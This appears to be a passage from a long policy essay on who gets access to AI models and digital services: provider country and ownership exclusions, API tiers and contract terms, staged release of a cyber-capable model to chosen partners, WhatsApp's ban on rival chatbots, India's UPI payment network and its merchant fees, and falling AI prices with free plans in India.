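Each of the three companies publishes a list of places where it offers its models, so countries not on the list are excluded by default. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba have all been missing from the lists. OpenAI also applies its list to its customers' users. For example, a developer in Nairobi may build a language tutor on an OpenAI model but may not offer it to people in Tehran.

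The companies exclude China mostly by their own decision, whereas American sanctions leave them little choice about Iran, North Korea and Cuba. In September 2025 Anthropic extended this exclusion to any company, wherever it operates, in which owners from an unsupported country such as China directly or indirectly hold more than half the shares. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to distil competing models.

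Suppose a Shanghai company owns 49% of a design firm in Singapore. The firm can use Claude. If the Shanghai company buys another 2%, the firm has to stop, even though its staff and work haven't changed. Anthropic can't investigate every customer, and an ownership threshold is easy to apply. But the threshold excludes harmless companies, while determined users, judging by the transfer stations, often get in anyway.

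The providers also exclude some uses. Google does not let developers use the Gemini API for medical advice or in any service that people under 18 are likely to use. So the library's AI tutor could not use the API if schoolchildren use the computers. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit many early versions of models to testing, unless Google has listed or approved them for commercial use. OpenAI forbids individuals to use outputs about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as whether to rent them a flat.

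These limits protect people from unreliable systems and the companies from lawsuits. But Google offers its own Gemini app to teenagers, so its ban on services for under-18s also keeps developers who use its API out of a market that Google serves. A small company could probably meet a published safety standard for AI tutors for children, as telephone makers met the FCC's, but the API terms do not include one.

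### A new developer's first day

Suppose a teacher in Ghana builds a physics tutor for adults in evening classes. She opens an account, buys a few dollars of credit and can start within minutes, without having to persuade a committee as the startup in Pune must. Her spending tier, which rises with the amount she has paid, determines what she can do that day.

In 2025 Anthropic limited customers in its lowest tier, who had bought at least $5 of credit, to 8,000 output tokens a minute on its mid-sized Sonnet models. That is enough for 16 answers of 500 tokens, so if all 40 people in the class asked a question at once, 24 would have to wait. Customers who had bought $400 of credit could get 400,000 tokens a minute, or 800 answers, but $400 is a much bigger expense for a teacher in Ghana than for a software company in San Francisco.

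Customers may also have to prove who they are. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate when it asks to verify their identity and how they use the service. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such checks make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts. They also exclude people who lack an accepted document or don't want to hand one to a foreign company.

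Google lets developers start for free within a quota, but it uses their prompts and the model's answers to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. Paying customers are exempt. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google gives free users the same protection as paying ones, probably because of data protection law. It also requires developers to use the paid service for any app they offer to people there. A student in Lyon can therefore experiment for free with more privacy than the teacher in Ghana, but has to pay once a French classmate uses the app.

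Some rationing is hard to avoid while chips are scarce. Published tiers are fairer than case-by-case approval because a newcomer can see what the next tier costs, but how much someone pays in advance is a poor measure of their need or trustworthiness.

### Notice before a model changes or disappears

Anthropic can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend access sooner if it believes the customer has broken certain rules or if serving that customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so if an app that earns $50,000 a month goes down for two weeks, its maker bears the whole loss. Customers can also leave whenever they like, but they usually have more to lose than Anthropic does if the contract ends suddenly.

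ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a tracker's record of the contract as of August 2026, shows that OpenAI's business customers may leave if OpenAI materially reduces the service. They have five business days after OpenAI's message to decide, and must then give 30 days' notice. A two-person company on holiday that week would lose the right. According to ConductAtlas, Google may stop a service entirely, and promises reasonable notice only "where reasonably possible".

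Individuals have even less to rely on. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to withdraw its service "at any time without notice", although it says it will try to give reasonable warning. OpenAI promises individuals advance notice and a refund for anything they have paid for but not used.

The companies often give more warning than their contracts require. Anthropic's guidance for developers, for example, has promised at least 60 days before it retires a public model. Even that can be short for a company that has built a model into a larger system. Providers have good reasons to retire models. Old ones occupy chips that could run better ones, and a provider must be able to act immediately if criminals find a way to misuse a model. The risk of misuse justifies emergency suspensions but not a 30-day limit for routine changes.

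### Models that go to chosen partners first

A provider can also withhold a model from general release and choose who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in credits.

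The safety argument is that defenders should find the flaws before attackers can use a similar model. Pesoli and colleagues write that Mozilla reported 271 flaws that Mythos had identified for version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them serious. An earlier Claude model had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users got the repairs without doing anything. A model that very few organisations could use still benefited millions of people by default.

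Partners had only about five months to repair their software, because by September Zhipu's open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Everyone else got only the repairs that partners passed on. A bank in the programme could use Mythos Preview to search its own payment system for flaws, but a credit union outside it that had written its own software could not, and the credit union's system was no safer in September than in April.

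Access was worth most to organisations that already had large security teams. Pesoli and colleagues argue that such models make it easy to find suspected flaws, but people still have to confirm each one, repair it and release the new version. A volunteer project with two maintainers may receive more reports than it can handle. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that defenders cannot safely depend on a few providers for access, and recommend using open-weight models alongside the strongest closed ones.

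Anthropic chose the partners itself, based on their responsibility for software that many people depend on. That criterion is sensible, and the makers of the main operating systems would be hard to leave out. But several partners also sell AI or cloud services, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. They learned what the next generation of models could do months before their smaller competitors, which helps a company decide what to build and whom to hire. Anthropic did not hold a public competition for places, unlike South Korea, which held one for its AI service.

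OpenAI took a somewhat more open approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it introduced in February 2026. Individual security workers could apply and verify their identity to use its models with fewer restrictions. A consultant who works for rural hospitals is more likely to get access under such a rule than under one that requires an invitation. The risk is that some of the additional people who get access may be dishonest.

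Companies never release some of their models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the strongest could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

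Under internal-only release, nobody outside the company gains directly from using the model. The company can still use it to write software, do research and improve the next model, so its owners may benefit before its customers do. If an internal model lets the company do twelve months of research in nine, then after three years the company is a year ahead of where it would have been, and competitors who can use only its public models fall behind by some part of that year.

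The safety concern may still be sincere, since a company that holds back a model gives up sales. Releasing a model that could be used to attack hospitals would also be worse than unfairness among software firms. But the company that gains from the delay also judges the danger. An outside assessor with access to the model could check whether the danger is real and whether it applies to every use or only some. If the danger is hacking, for example, the company might safely release a version that refuses security work but keeps its other abilities.

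### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

A company that controls access to an audience can exclude AI developers, much as a company that controls a model can exclude customers. Meta lets businesses send and receive messages on WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users, through a paid interface. In October 2025 it changed the terms to ban AI providers from the interface when AI is the "primary" thing they offer. Existing services had until 15 January 2026 to leave. An airline could still use a chatbot to rebook flights, because the AI was incidental to its business. Meta reserved the right to decide which services the ban covered.

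The ban cut off ChatGPT, which more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI. It also cut off Microsoft's Copilot and smaller assistants such as Luzia, from Spain, and Zapia, which serves Latin America. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta argued that general chatbots sent far more messages than the system was built for, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and their own websites. The cost of the messages was a real concern, but a company can address it by charging for messages or limiting them, without excluding every rival.

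The loss was greatest for people who had never used an assistant outside WhatsApp. Someone with an old phone and little storage may have few other apps, but could use ChatGPT on WhatsApp by saving a phone number. After 15 January, that person's only option was Meta AI.

Competition authorities reacted quickly. Italy's authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy during the investigation. The European Commission opened a case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that the ban appeared to break competition law and that the Commission intended to order temporary access. Brazil's authority, CADE, ordered a suspension in January and upheld it in March.

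In March 2026 Meta said it would let the rival chatbots it had banned from WhatsApp back on in Europe for twelve months, for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. It made a similar offer in Brazil. The dispute in both places then shifted from whether rivals may enter to what they must pay. A rival would pay about €30 to €80 a month in fees for a user who gets 20 answers a day, which is more than a common paid chatbot subscription. No company could offer a free assistant to many people at that price. The fee may keep out small assistants as effectively as the ban did, and only regulators with access to Meta's accounts can tell how far it exceeds the cost of carrying the messages.

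### Equal treatment and the right to leave

A duty of non-discrimination would require a provider to offer the same terms to all customers in the same position, and to treat its own products no better. Telephone and electricity companies have long worked under such duties. For AI, the duty would stop Meta from admitting its own assistant while excluding others, and make it harder for Anthropic to cut off a coding startup because a competitor might buy it.

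Equal prices would not be enough. If Meta charged every chatbot 10 cents a message, including its own, Meta AI's fees would stay within Meta, while a rival would lose the money it paid. A regulator would have to compare the fee with the actual cost, which takes time and requires good accounts. Providers also need to be able to refuse a suspicious customer immediately. A workable duty would probably allow this but require the provider to give a reason and let the customer appeal to somebody independent.

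Who has access during a dispute matters almost as much as the final decision. The Hush-A-Phone's maker had to wait years, whereas Italy's order kept rival chatbots on WhatsApp during the investigation. If Meta wins, it will have carried rivals' messages for a while, which seems less harmful than a startup closing even though it was in the right.

Portability, the ability to take one's data and settings to another provider, makes it easier to leave a provider, though it does not make the provider treat anyone well. When the WhatsApp ban took effect, ChatGPT users could keep their conversations by linking them to an OpenAI account, but Copilot users could not transfer theirs because Microsoft had never asked them to log in. A business would also want to move its instructions, test results and any model it had fine-tuned, but the model usually stays on the provider's computers. The EU's Data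 Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it will ban charges for switching. It is less clear how much this helps a customer whose fine-tuned model cannot run anywhere else.

Portability is most useful where several providers offer something similar, as with everyday chatbots. It would not have given Luzia another app with three billion users, or a credit union another model like Mythos. For staged release, a more useful rule would require the company to publish its conditions for admission and a date by which it must either widen access or explain why not. The credit union could then apply and would know how long it might have to wait. This rule would not cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, because there would be no partners whose terms others could ask for.

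## India's free payment network

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a shared network for moving money between bank accounts by phone. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which banks own and the central bank oversees, launched it in 2016. Any approved app can send money to an account at any participating bank, whichever app the recipient uses. Meta could shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp because it controlled access to WhatsApp's users, but no app has that power over UPI.

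PIB calls UPI a key component of India's "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared digital systems, such as a national identity number or a payment network, that both public bodies and private companies can build on. A body acting for the public runs the shared system and sets the rules, and companies compete on the parts that customers see.

### One payment from app to bank

Suppose Meena buys vegetables for ₹120, about $1.25, at a market stall in Nagpur. She pays with PhonePe, an app that Walmart controls, and the stallholder displays a printed code from Google Pay. When Meena scans the code, PhonePe reads the stallholder's payment address, which works like an email address and stands in for a bank account number. She checks the name, enters the amount and types her PIN.

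PhonePe isn't a bank, so it sends the request through a partner bank to NPCI's switch, the computer system that connects all the banks. The switch identifies the stallholder's bank and sends Meena's bank a request to release the money. Her bank checks the PIN, which PhonePe cannot read, and deducts ₹120. The switch then passes the payment to the stallholder's bank, which adds ₹120 to the stallholder's account. PhonePe never holds the money. This takes a few seconds, and the banks settle what they owe each other later.

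Meena did not have to ask which app the stallholder used, because a code from one app works with all the others. The central bank insisted on this in 2020, when some companies still issued codes that only their own customers could scan. The stallholder needs a sticker instead of a card machine and pays no fee. Free Press Journal's *UPI Digital Payments To Remain Free For Now, Centre Says* (2025) reports that NPCI allowed banks to charge merchants 0.30% in 2019, but the government ended such fees in January 2020. A stall that takes ₹100,000 a month would have paid ₹300 at the old rate.

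Nobody joins UPI automatically. Meena had to install an app and link her bank account, and people without a phone or an account are left out. But any user can pay any stall that has a code, even if one of them has just joined.

### Reach and effects

UPI processed 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, worth ₹31.13 trillion (about $327 billion), according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of the year it carried 86.7% of India's non-cash payments by number but only 9.6% by value, because large transfers mostly go through other systems. Free Press Journal's *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November* puts daily use at more than five times its January 2022 level. The average payment fell from ₹1,802 to ₹1,259 over that period as people began using UPI for smaller purchases.

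More than 500 million people, about a third of the population, use the network, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). The finance ministry told parliament's Standing Committee on Finance in early 2026 that use was growing much faster in cities than elsewhere. The ministry expects another 600 million users over the next five to seven years, half of them with basic phones.

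UPI's effect on small shops is harder to establish than its reach. In a government-commissioned survey that TaxTMI summarises, 94% of small merchants had adopted UPI and 57% reported higher sales after going digital. The survey had no comparison group of similar shops that took only cash, so sales might have risen anyway.

UPI may also help small traders borrow, because it gives them a bank record of daily income to show a lender, which cash sales don't provide. The record covers only UPI payments, so a lender could still underestimate the income of a stall that takes much of its money in cash.

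### Why two apps handle most payments

PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Meena can pay anyone from any app, so she gains nothing from choosing the one her friends use. The usual explanation for such concentration, that people join a service like WhatsApp because their friends are on it, therefore does not apply here.

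The two apps lead partly because their wealthy parent companies could pay for years of cashback, small rewards for making a payment. In the same government-commissioned survey, 52% of users named cashback as a key reason for adopting digital payments. Habit then kept users on the apps, much as it kept people on Bing after the payments in the search experiment had ended. NPCI's own rules also delayed one strong competitor, WhatsApp, by limiting how many people could use its payment service until the end of 2024. By then the two leaders had 85.1% of the market.

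A new payment app today has to attract customers without earning anything from their payments. If it pays ₹50 in cashback to attract a user, it won't recover that money even after she makes a thousand ordinary payments, because merchants pay no fee. It has to sell her something else, such as a loan or insurance, or charge other companies to advertise to her. PhonePe and Google Pay can do this more cheaply because they can show each offer to hundreds of millions of people. AI companies that give away subscriptions in India are also counting on later sales.

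### The 30% cap

In November 2020 NPCI announced a cap of 30% on any app's share of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. It gave apps already above the limit until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and later to 31 December 2026. On 30 November 2026 Business Standard reported that NPCI would probably postpone the cap a third time, perhaps for a shorter period, but had not yet decided. So neither of the apps the cap was aimed at has ever had to comply with it.

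An app over the limit would have to stop accepting new users, but its existing customers could keep using it. If UPI keeps growing at November's annual rate of 21% and existing PhonePe and Google Pay customers make no more payments than they do now, PhonePe's share would fall below 30% in just over two years and Google Pay's in about four months. In practice it would take longer, because existing customers usually increase their use.

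PhonePe's founder, Sameer Nigam, replies that the company's size does not keep anyone out, because 600 million people have yet to join UPI and any company may compete for them. This is true, but they are harder to reach than the first 500 million. Half are expected to have basic phones, and many live in places where few shops take digital payments. A newcomer without fee income would start with the least profitable customers.

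The cap is also meant to limit the damage if a large app fails. A PhonePe outage could interrupt more than 350 million payments on an average day. Rahul Chari, PhonePe's technology chief, calls this risk "a solved engineering problem" and points out that one app can fully replace another. That is true for someone who has a second app installed and linked to a bank account, but Meena, at the stall with one app and no cash, would have to leave without her vegetables.

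Chari's argument also weakens the case against the cap. If users can switch apps so easily, a new user whom PhonePe turns away loses very little, because they can use another app to pay the same people from the same bank account. On a closed network, a user who was turned away couldn't pay the friends and shops on it.

The two apps' combined share has fallen by eight percentage points in two years without enforcement, as smaller rivals gained share. This supports waiting a little longer, though at that pace PhonePe alone would need more than a decade to get below 30%. NPCI could also raise the limit, but even at 40%, PhonePe would be about five points over.

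### Who pays for a price of zero

Running UPI costs an estimated ₹207 billion a year, or about $2.2 billion, according to Outlook Business. Policy Circle's *UPI MDR debate* counts about 242 billion payments in the year to March 2026, so each one costs roughly 86 paise, just under one US cent. Banks and payment companies pay most of the cost.

The government runs an incentive scheme that pays banks and apps a percentage of shop payments of up to ₹2,000. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Finance that these incentives had covered only 11% of the industry's costs between 2021 and 2025. The government paid out ₹24.8 billion in 2023–24 and ₹19.2 billion in 2024–25, a fall of 23%, while the number of payments rose by 42%. The ministry also used to announce the scheme in the last month of the financial year, so banks had to invest before they knew how much subsidy they would get.

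The ministry concluded that a zero fee makes UPI "financially unsustainable". That seems too strong for the banking system as a whole. India's commercial banks made a record profit of ₹4.01 trillion in 2024–25, and UPI's entire cost is about 5% of that. Banks also save money when customers withdraw less cash. But the costs and the gains fall on different companies. Meena's bank has to maintain the systems that check her PIN and move her money, while PhonePe owns the app where she might see a loan offer.

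### Charging larger merchants

The law protecting the zero price lasted less than seven years, though it had looked strong. In June 2025, the finance ministry called talk of a merchant fee "completely false, baseless, and misleading", Goreja reports in *Baseless, false*. The parliamentary committee recommended a fee for larger merchants in March 2026, and by late August Parliament had made one possible, according to Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026). Under the change, a steering committee headed by NPCI decides on any fee, according to the Ministry of Finance's *No Charges for UPI Users* (2026). The steering committee could later raise the rate without another vote in Parliament.

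In September, NPCI announced that merchants would pay 0.4% on purchases above ₹2,000, with a maximum fee of ₹300. *UPI fee* (Malik, 2026) lists exemptions for merchants who collect up to ₹100,000 a month through UPI codes and for code payments in rural and semi-urban areas. Transfers between individuals stay free. The fee was due to start on 15 October, but two days earlier NPCI postponed it until after the Diwali festival on 8 November. On 1 December there was still no new date. Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) had reported in October that 1 January was possible, along with a wider exemption for merchants with a yearly turnover of up to ₹4 million.

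G. Padmanabhan, a former executive director of the central bank, argues that free payments served their purpose while UPI was new, but that some transactions should now help pay for security and upkeep (ISAS, 2026). For example, a furniture shop that sells a sofa for ₹50,000 gets a fast and reliable payment, but banks currently bear the whole cost because the state incentive doesn't cover purchases of that size. Under the new terms, the shop would pay ₹200, which NPCI says is much less than a credit card payment would cost.

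Traders reply that their margins are thin. If an electronics shop makes ₹90 of profit on a ₹3,000 phone, a ₹12 fee takes 13% of that profit. NPCI forbids merchants to add the fee to a customer's bill, but they can raise their prices or ask for cash. The ₹2,000 threshold is also fixed, so inflation would shrink the free part even if nobody changed the rule. With inflation at 5% a year, something that costs ₹1,500 today would cost more than ₹2,000 in six years.

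*The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (Mondal, 2026) reports that the fee would affect less than 4% of payments but perhaps 20% of total payment value. Charging the full 0.4% on those payments would raise about ₹250 billion a year, more than UPI costs to run. The ₹300 maximum and lower rates for fuel, insurance and share trading would reduce the total, possibly by a lot.

The fee is also supposed to help small apps compete, but it would do so only partly. Customers' banks would get 40% of it, payment gateways 30%, the apps 20% and the apps' partner banks 10%, according to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). The app would earn ₹2.40 on the ₹3,000 phone, so a newcomer could recover ₹50 of cashback after 21 such purchases. But if fee-paying purchases follow the overall market, PhonePe and Google Pay would get 77% of the apps' share. A higher rate for an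 app's first few million customers would support competition more directly.

The opposition politician Randeep Surjewala has proposed charging the dominant foreign-owned apps instead. Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) puts the proposed fee at $50 million to $100 million a year. Even if Walmart and Google each paid $100 million, the total would only roughly replace the government's subsidy and cover about 9% of UPI's costs. The fee would make the companies that gain most from the network contribute to it, but somebody would still have to pay the rest.

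### What openness did and did not spread

A few very large companies also grew on top of the Web's free protocols, but UPI gives its biggest apps less power over the basic service. If PhonePe charged Meena one rupee for each payment, she could install another app that evening. Her money would still be in the same bank, and the stallholder's code would still work. A private network with 45% of the market could charge her much more before she left.

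For this reason, openness spread the gains from using the network widely, and smaller apps have begun to get some of the gains from building on it. Openness did not divide customers among many apps, because people who can switch freely still need a reason to do so. A shared standard for AI assistants that let people move their records and connections between products would probably have a similar effect. The company with the largest assistant might keep most of its users but find it harder to overcharge them, and the companies running the shared system would still need someone to pay for it.

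## Falling prices, free versions and the cost of a language

Indian shoppers pay nothing to use UPI because the government kept the price at zero. AI companies mostly set their own prices, and the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Cheap AI could therefore reach many people without a public service or subsidy, but that depends on which prices have fallen and who keeps the savings.

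### The thousandfold fall

The fullest study of these prices is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They collected OpenRouter prices going back to July 2023 and daily token counts from January 2025. They added records of business customers' use of models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, up to June 2025. To compare models of similar ability, they rated them on an index that combines eight tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills.

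Both sources cover companies that use models through an API, so they leave out people who use chat apps. OpenRouter's customers are mainly young companies that make apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent tokens. A hospital or a school may buy quite differently.

The lowest price for GPT-4's level of ability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, originally cost $30 per million input tokens, and a thousandth of that is three cents. The price of matching o1, a stronger model from 2024, fell at least as quickly.

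Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed. Through 2025 it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers kept moving to better models, so they got better answers instead of smaller bills. Developers of closed models encouraged this by keeping each model at its launch price and releasing its successor at a similar price. In a given week, only 1.8% of closed models changed price, compared with 5.5% of open ones.

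At the same level of measured ability, open models were 87% to 90% cheaper than closed ones. Nagle and Yue found a similar gap, but they also studied OpenRouter, so their result is not independent confirmation. Competition among hosts helps explain the difference. The number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the new hosts ran open models. Open models' share of tokens rose to 45% in August 2025 but fell back to 25% by December, for reasons that go beyond price.

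### What customers do when the price falls

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 1.11 by comparing hosts that sold the same open model on the same day, which kept differences in quality between models from distorting the result.

Suppose a host sells 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million, taking in $100, and then halves its price. With an elasticity of 1.11, it would sell about 216 million tokens and take in $108. With an elasticity of exactly one, it would sell 200 million and still take in $100.

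But many of those additional tokens come from customers switching from rival hosts, which wouldn't happen if every host halved its price on the same day. If the elasticity for the whole market were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, use would rise by 41% and total spending would fall from $100 to $71. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate the market-wide figure, but they expect it to be well below their 1.11. They conclude that the Jevons paradox, in which lower prices raise total spending, is unlikely in the short run.

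The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host itself, partly by price. Companies may take a year or more to find new uses for cheaper AI, and use has grown enormously as prices have fallen. But in the first months, a price cut probably helps companies that already use AI more than it helps new users.

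### Old abilities, the best models and whole tasks

A customer has to switch models to benefit from the falling price of a given level of ability. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, still cost $10 per million output tokens in November 2026. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) calculates the cost of a hypothetical customer-service bot at that month's list prices. For 100,000 English chats a month, the bill is $600 on GPT-4o, $100 on the newer GPT-5 mini, $72 on DeepSeek's Flash model at peak hours and about $38 on a model from India's Sarvam. The paper does not compare the quality of the answers, but a company that set up its bot in 2024 and hasn't switched models since may be paying several times more than it needs to.

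Prices of the very best models have risen, according to *The Substitution Wave in AI* by the investor Tunguz (2026). Tunguz relies mostly on what a few AI buyers have said, which is weaker evidence than a systematic price series. But the claim fits the 2025 finding by Demirer and colleagues that each additional point on the ability index went with a price about 4% higher. At that rate, a model that scores ten points higher costs nearly 50% more.

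The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as their price. An agent's errand in the South Korean example used 200 times as many tokens as a chatbot's answer, so the price per token would have to fall 200-fold for the errand to cost what the answer did. Tunguz quotes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as saying that sending easier requests to cheaper models has in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grows exponentially.

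Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, compared two models on 100 legal tasks. Anthropic's closed Opus model cost $954 and fully completed 14% of the tasks. An open Kimi model that Harvey had trained further cost $84 and fully completed 15%. Each fully completed task therefore cost about $68 with Opus and $5.60 with Kimi, not counting the cost of Harvey's training or of paying lawyers to find and fix the failures. Harvey chose the tasks and trained the Kimi model, so other firms may not save as much.

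Lindy, which sells AI assistants, reported saving millions of dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek. As with Airbnb, customers gain only if the company passes on some of the savings.

### Free versions and who pays for them

Most individuals never see a price per token. They use a free chatbot, which has limits, or pay a fixed monthly fee. OpenAI's cheapest paid plan in India is ChatGPT Go, at ₹399 a month, or a little over $4. When Go launched in August 2025, OpenAI said it allowed ten times as many messages as the free plan (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*). Go also has a longer memory of past conversations and more tools for analysing data.

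Since late August 2026, logged-in adults in India on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans have seen advertisements below its answers. The more expensive plans still have no advertisements, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. OpenAI says that it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and does not show people's chats to advertisers. More than 50 brands were due to take part at the start, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026).

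A rough calculation shows why OpenAI wants the advertising. Suppose a free user asks ten questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At GPT-5 mini's list price, this costs about 38 cents a month. A Go subscriber who asks ten times as many questions costs $3.75 and pays about $4.20, which leaves enough to support one free user. OpenAI's real costs are probably lower than its list prices, and many subscribers use much less than their limit. Still, subscribers at Indian prices cannot support a very large number of free users.

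Investors cover much of the rest, hoping that free users will later bring in money. They can withdraw that support if growth disappoints, so a free version's funding is less secure than its large audience suggests. Advertisers are a steadier source, but they will pay less to reach people with little to spend, so the free version may be most generous where the audience is rich.

Free access is also the easiest to cut when chips run short. In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator was so popular that OpenAI delayed it for free users and planned to limit them to three images a day. That November, Google stopped promising free users a fixed number of questions to its newest model and warned that the daily limit could change often. Neither company had to break a contract to do this. With paying customers, suppliers can limit use by raising the price instead. DeepSeek, for example, charges twice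 as much for its API at peak hours.

### India's free year

In 2025 three AI companies offered Indians paid plans for free. The AI search company Perplexity went first, in July, with a free year of its Pro plan, normally $200, for the 360 million customers of the phone company Airtel. OpenAI made its Go plan free for a year from 4 November. Google gave some customers of Airtel's rival Jio 18 months of its AI Pro plan, worth ₹35,100 (about $370), according to Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*.

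The companies wanted users more than immediate income. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, argued in a Rest of World report carried by Scroll.in that the Airtel deal would help Perplexity "remain in the game" and raise more money. Perplexity's valuation rose after the offer began. The same report mentions Free Basics, Facebook's plan to give Indians free access to a small set of websites. India's telecoms regulator blocked it in 2016 by banning data prices that varied by content. Like Free Basics, the AI offers gave a large foreign company a head start with people who had little experience of the alternatives, though the AI offers did not restrict which websites people could visit.

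Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports, using estimates from the app-tracking firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures, that Indians downloaded the Perplexity app 56 million times while its offer to Airtel customers was open to new users. Even if every download was by a different Airtel customer, five in six customers did not take up the offer. They had to activate it themselves, so it was not a default.

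Perplexity stopped accepting new free users on 16 January 2026, and downloads fell by more than 90% over the following six months. Use fell much less, from a peak of 22 million monthly users in October 2025 to 14 million in July 2026, compared with about 2.6 million before the offer. But each person's free year began on the day they activated it, so most of those who joined after July 2025 still had free access. The July figure is therefore weak evidence of how many will stay once they have to pay.

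Perplexity's monthly income from its Indian mobile app rose from $70,000 in December to $156,000 in July, which is still only about one cent per active user. At the normal price of $200 a year, July's income equals roughly 10,000 subscriptions, or fewer than one for every thousand users. These figures exclude people who pay on the website. Some of the growth may come from people who forgot to cancel, because the free plans renewed automatically and Sensor Tower cannot distinguish those customers from willing ones.

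ChatGPT Go has the same rule. The first free years ended in early November 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned that the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless users cancel. A user who does nothing keeps the benefit during the free year, then starts paying about ₹4,800 a year.

Subscribers who start to cancel may get a lower price than those who stay. Kanchwala reports that some who began cancelling, gave price as their reason and said they would switch to Google's Gemini were offered Go at ₹99 a month for three months. OpenAI has not explained who qualifies. If the offer works as described, customers who don't know to try cancelling pay four times as much for those three months, and those who most need the discount may not find it.

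Jio stopped giving new users Google's AI Pro plan for free in November 2026, according to *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026). Jio's earliest free subscriptions should last until spring 2027.

### Who uses AI, and what it is worth to them

India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, an OpenAI executive said in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), the last published count, from February, was more than 100 million. That was only about 7% of the population. In South Korea, about 45% of people used some kind of AI in 2025, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

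India accounted for about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but 1% of purchases in those apps, according to Sensor Tower figures in *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, a TechCrunch report from February 2026 reposted on poweredbyai.app. Free versions have reached many people who would not have bought a subscription, but those people currently contribute little to the cost.

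AI use still rises with income. Anthropic's September 2025 study of its customers found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. Singapore used Claude more than four times as much as expected for its population, and India about a quarter as much as expected. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these figures exaggerate the gap for everyday use. A 2025 study of ChatGPT by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, found that by May of that year its use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Even so, a wide gap can last for years when fast growth starts from a low base.

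AI use also varies with education within countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Since the basic version was free, price alone cannot explain the difference.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion a year in consumer surplus, the money value of what people gain from using a product. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which they multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, so on this estimate users kept most of the value.

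The $97 billion figure is uncertain because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Adding up dollars also gives more weight to richer people. A lawyer in Boston might ask for $200 to go without a chatbot for a month, while a student in Patna might accept $5, even if the student depends on it more. A low surplus in a poor country may therefore reflect low incomes rather than a small benefit.

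### More tokens for the same sentence

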